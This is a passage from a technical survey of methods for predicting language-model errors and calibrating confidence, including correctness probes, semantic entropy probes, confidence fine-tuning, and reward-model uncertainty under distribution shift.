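| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its probabilities for arithmetic were poor. On story completion, it gave nearly every question a low score, which was worse than always answering 0.5. Neither version trained on math word problems, so the last row shows how variety in the training questions affected results on a new task. Ranking and calibration both improved, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

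P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models, A and B, of equal size but with different training data. On questions that only A could answer, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions that only B could answer, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. The predictors had therefore learned a little that was specific to each model.

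### What counts as out-of-distribution

The developers of an X-ray classifier can compare a new image with the training images. But the text used to train a language model can run to trillions of words, and companies often don't disclose it. When they don't, nobody outside the company can tell how common a question was in that text or whether it appeared word for word.

The error predictor's training set is much smaller than the language model's, and its developers do know what it contains. Most studies therefore call a question OOD if it differs from the questions in that smaller set, even if the language model was trained on many like it. For example, trivia is OOD for an error predictor trained on mathematics, though any large language model's training data includes a lot of trivia.

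Researchers use several proxies for unfamiliarity. The most common is a new domain or task, such as testing on code after training on trivia. Another is a later date, since a model's training data can't include events after its cutoff. The right answer to an old question, such as who leads a country, can also change over time, and errors recorded before the change are then out of date.

A third substitute is harder questions, which models answer correctly less often. This is a form of label shift, so it can ruin calibration even if the ranking stays the same. It may explain much of the difference between ranking and calibration results in these studies.

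The substitutes are hard to separate in practice because a change of task usually also changes the difficulty and the length of the answers. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own tests in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*.

### Correctness probes on new datasets

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, using training data that was increasingly different from the test data. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the most uncertain answers are discarded. A perfect ranking of the answers scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.

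The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on short-answer questions. The probe is a small network that reads a middle layer. The alternative, which needs no training on errors, is the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. The last column combines the two, relying more on this probability the further a question is from the probe's training data.

| Training data for the probe | Probe | Answer probability | Combination |
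|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Several other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The probe was better than the answer probability only on familiar data. Training it on several datasets gave better results than training it on one with the same total number of examples. Combining the probe with the answer probability kept the probe's advantage on familiar questions and lost little on unfamiliar ones.

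The answer probability could not serve as a fallback for long answers, where it was no better than random. The probe's score on long answers fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less on unfamiliar data. These results depend partly on the marking method. On short answers, the middle-layer probe trained on several datasets from a different task kept 71% of its score when a language model judged the test answers, compared with 56% under the standard marking.

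Simple probes worked well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contained the necessary information, but the relation between hidden states and correctness changed between datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several probes did not make them generalise reliably.

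One possible reason is that probes learn shortcuts. If right answers to trivia questions tend to be short, a probe can score well by measuring length, then fail on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) removed such shortcuts by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, in equal proportions for right and wrong answers, and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. Neither the answer's length nor the added word is enough to predict this label alone, so the probe has to combine the word with some sign of whether the answer is right.

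The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, using three small models, and were also tested on two other question sets. For Gemma-2-2b, the probe trained on the new labels had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA, slightly below the ordinary probe's 0.77. On the other two sets, its AUROC was 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for the ordinary probe. Across all three models, the new labels helped in five of six out-of-distribution tests, but ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the models. The two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different words, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

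### Learning from disagreement instead of errors

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe on disagreement among a model's answers instead of on the model's errors. The method samples ten answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all ten agree. The probe learns to predict whether this entropy is high or low from the hidden states of a single answer.

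On familiar tasks, the probes trained on disagreement detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, and their average AUROC differed by −2.0 to +2.8 points, depending on the model. On a task left out of training, they were better by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The paper suggests that disagreement is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts, so training on it may teach a probe which topics the model often gets wrong in one dataset. Sampling ten answers to each new question worked better still, but takes ten times as much computation.

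Because this method needs no correct answers, developers could train the probe on unlabelled questions from deployment. Like ensembles, though, the method fails on errors that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, and the probe learns to predict low uncertainty for that answer.

### Training the language model itself

Changing a language model's internal features may help predict its errors more than reading them does. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) uses graded answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks to compare a probe on an unchanged model with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small number of adjustable parameters. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods and were almost as useful as the full 20,000.

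Kapoor and colleagues then trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones about the same subjects. The probe did not transfer well, but the fine-tuned model did, and it even beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. Almost none of its training questions were about the social sciences, yet its estimates there were about as good as in other fields. These results are more encouraging than those of Stacey and colleagues, who used less data and mostly left the language model unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues' shifts were also milder in some respects, since a new question format leaves the subject the same.

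Kapoor and colleagues tested what the estimator had learned by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones while keeping the original labels. An estimator trained on this data could learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It did about as well as a probe, but much worse than the estimator trained on the real answers. So the original estimator had learned both to recognise hard topics and to judge answers. Only the first ability depends on a topic being as hard in deployment as in the training data.

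Transfer can fail even when the questions stay similar. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to state a numerical confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, while training on both brought broader gains.

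### Confidence trained on mathematics

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) uses reinforcement learning on 30,000 mathematics problems to train a model to state its confidence twice, before it starts to reason and after it has answered. The model attempts each problem several times. The target for the first confidence is the fraction of attempts that are right, so if 6 of 8 are right, it is 0.75 for every attempt. The target for the second is 1 if that attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward falls with the squared distance from each target, and a separate reward for right answers keeps the model from answering badly on purpose and stating low confidence.

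They tested the second confidence on new mathematics problems and on three other sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong). The table shows the values before and after training for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Test set | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
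| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, so learning from mathematical errors carried over to other subjects. On GPQA, however, the 7B model became much less overconfident without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was about 5%, both models remained far too confident.

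Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. For the 7B model this made almost no difference on mathematics, where the ECE was 0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without it. On SimpleQA it was 0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without it. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have had no reason to prefer the version without the swap. Finlay and colleagues trained all the methods on the same mathematics problems, so the study doesn't show whether training on a mixture of subjects would have worked better.

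### Keeping the uncertainty of an early model

EUA-Cal, from October 2026, has no separate error predictor. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that models are often best calibrated early in training, and that further training adds little accuracy but a lot of confidence. They save the early model with the help of a validation set, start again, and penalise the new model for departing from the early one's predictions:

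loss = ordinary loss + α · KL(early prediction, current prediction) + β · KL(prototype prediction, current prediction)

The prototype prediction is based on how close an example's features in the early model are to the average features of each class. The weights α and β are usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

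| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.067 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.183 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal more than halved the calibration error on SciQ and roughly halved it on the other two new sets, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge gave an ECE of 0.172 with the ordinary method and 0.036 with EUA-Cal. Most of the ordinary method's calibration error on that set therefore has little to do with unfamiliar questions. EUA-Cal removes much of this general overconfidence, but fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge would still have reduced its calibration error there by more than half. For the language models, Xie and colleagues report calibration and accuracy but not how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong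 ones.

### Frontier models and mixed training data

Users of the strongest commercial models usually can't read the models' hidden states or fine-tune them for confidence, so they need a predictor that works from text alone. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, generated by seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3.

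Strong models now make few mistakes on many benchmarks, which leaves an uncertainty estimator little to learn from. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which such models answer 20% to 80% of questions correctly, and added many questions about images, where errors are more common. They deliberately chose harder errors, but these are mistakes the models actually made.

On new questions from the same benchmarks, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. Stated confidence ranked answers poorly, but after a simple recalibration it had a lower ECE than Pinocchio (0.034 compared with 0.107).

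The researchers then left five benchmarks at a time out of training. The average AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones, a far smaller drop than with the probes. But many of the benchmarks are similar (four consist of mathematics problems, for example), so an excluded benchmark could closely resemble some of the training data. Pinocchio also receives the names of the benchmark and the model when they are available, and a hospital's own questions would have no benchmark name. Without the two names, Pinocchio's AUROC fell to 0.813.

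Pinocchio also had a mean AUROC of 0.814 on answers from 13 models outside its training set, including GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. When the training answers came from only the four strongest models, the mean AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding answers from two more weaker models raised it to 0.814. The weaker models added more examples as well as different mistakes, so the variety of mistakes alone may not explain the gain.

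Ranking again transferred better than calibration. On four open models not used to train Pinocchio, its AUROC was 0.81 but its ECE was 0.259. Refitting the probabilities on 100 labelled answers from each model cut the ECE to 0.058. A team adopting a new language model could grade that many answers in a day or two.

### Reward models

Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They show people pairs of answers and fit the model's scores r so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with high scores.

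The reward model's errors grow during this training, even if it was accurate at the start. This is partly because training keeps favouring answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer then has an average error of +1.77, or about +2.3 if there are 64 answers. Training also moves the chatbot towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Errors on held-out comparisons from the original data show neither effect.

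Developers can try to estimate the uncertainty from that fixed data. They know how probable each recorded answer is under the old and the new chatbot, so they can compute exact importance weights. But if the new chatbot makes each of the 200 words in an answer 5% more likely, the weight of that answer is about 17,000, and a few answers soon carry most of the total weight. Developers could also train several reward models and subtract the models' disagreement about an answer from its score. But if people in the original comparisons favoured long answers, every model may overrate length.

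The alternative is to have people compare new answers from the current chatbot and to record the reward model's errors before adding these comparisons to its training data. These errors are the ones that matter for the next step of training, though they go out of date as the chatbot changes. Developers should subtract the estimated uncertainty from the reward model's score when choosing which answers to reinforce, but favour answers with high uncertainty when choosing which ones people should compare, much as DEUP's agent added predicted error to explore.

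CALIBER and P(IK) differ in the same way. For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers from a fixed model and trained on labels for those answers, which would become inaccurate if the model later learned more. For CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues recomputed the targets from new attempts throughout training, so the targets continued to match the model's current errors. This was practical because a program can check most numerical answers to mathematics problems, whereas a person has to make each new comparison for a reward model.
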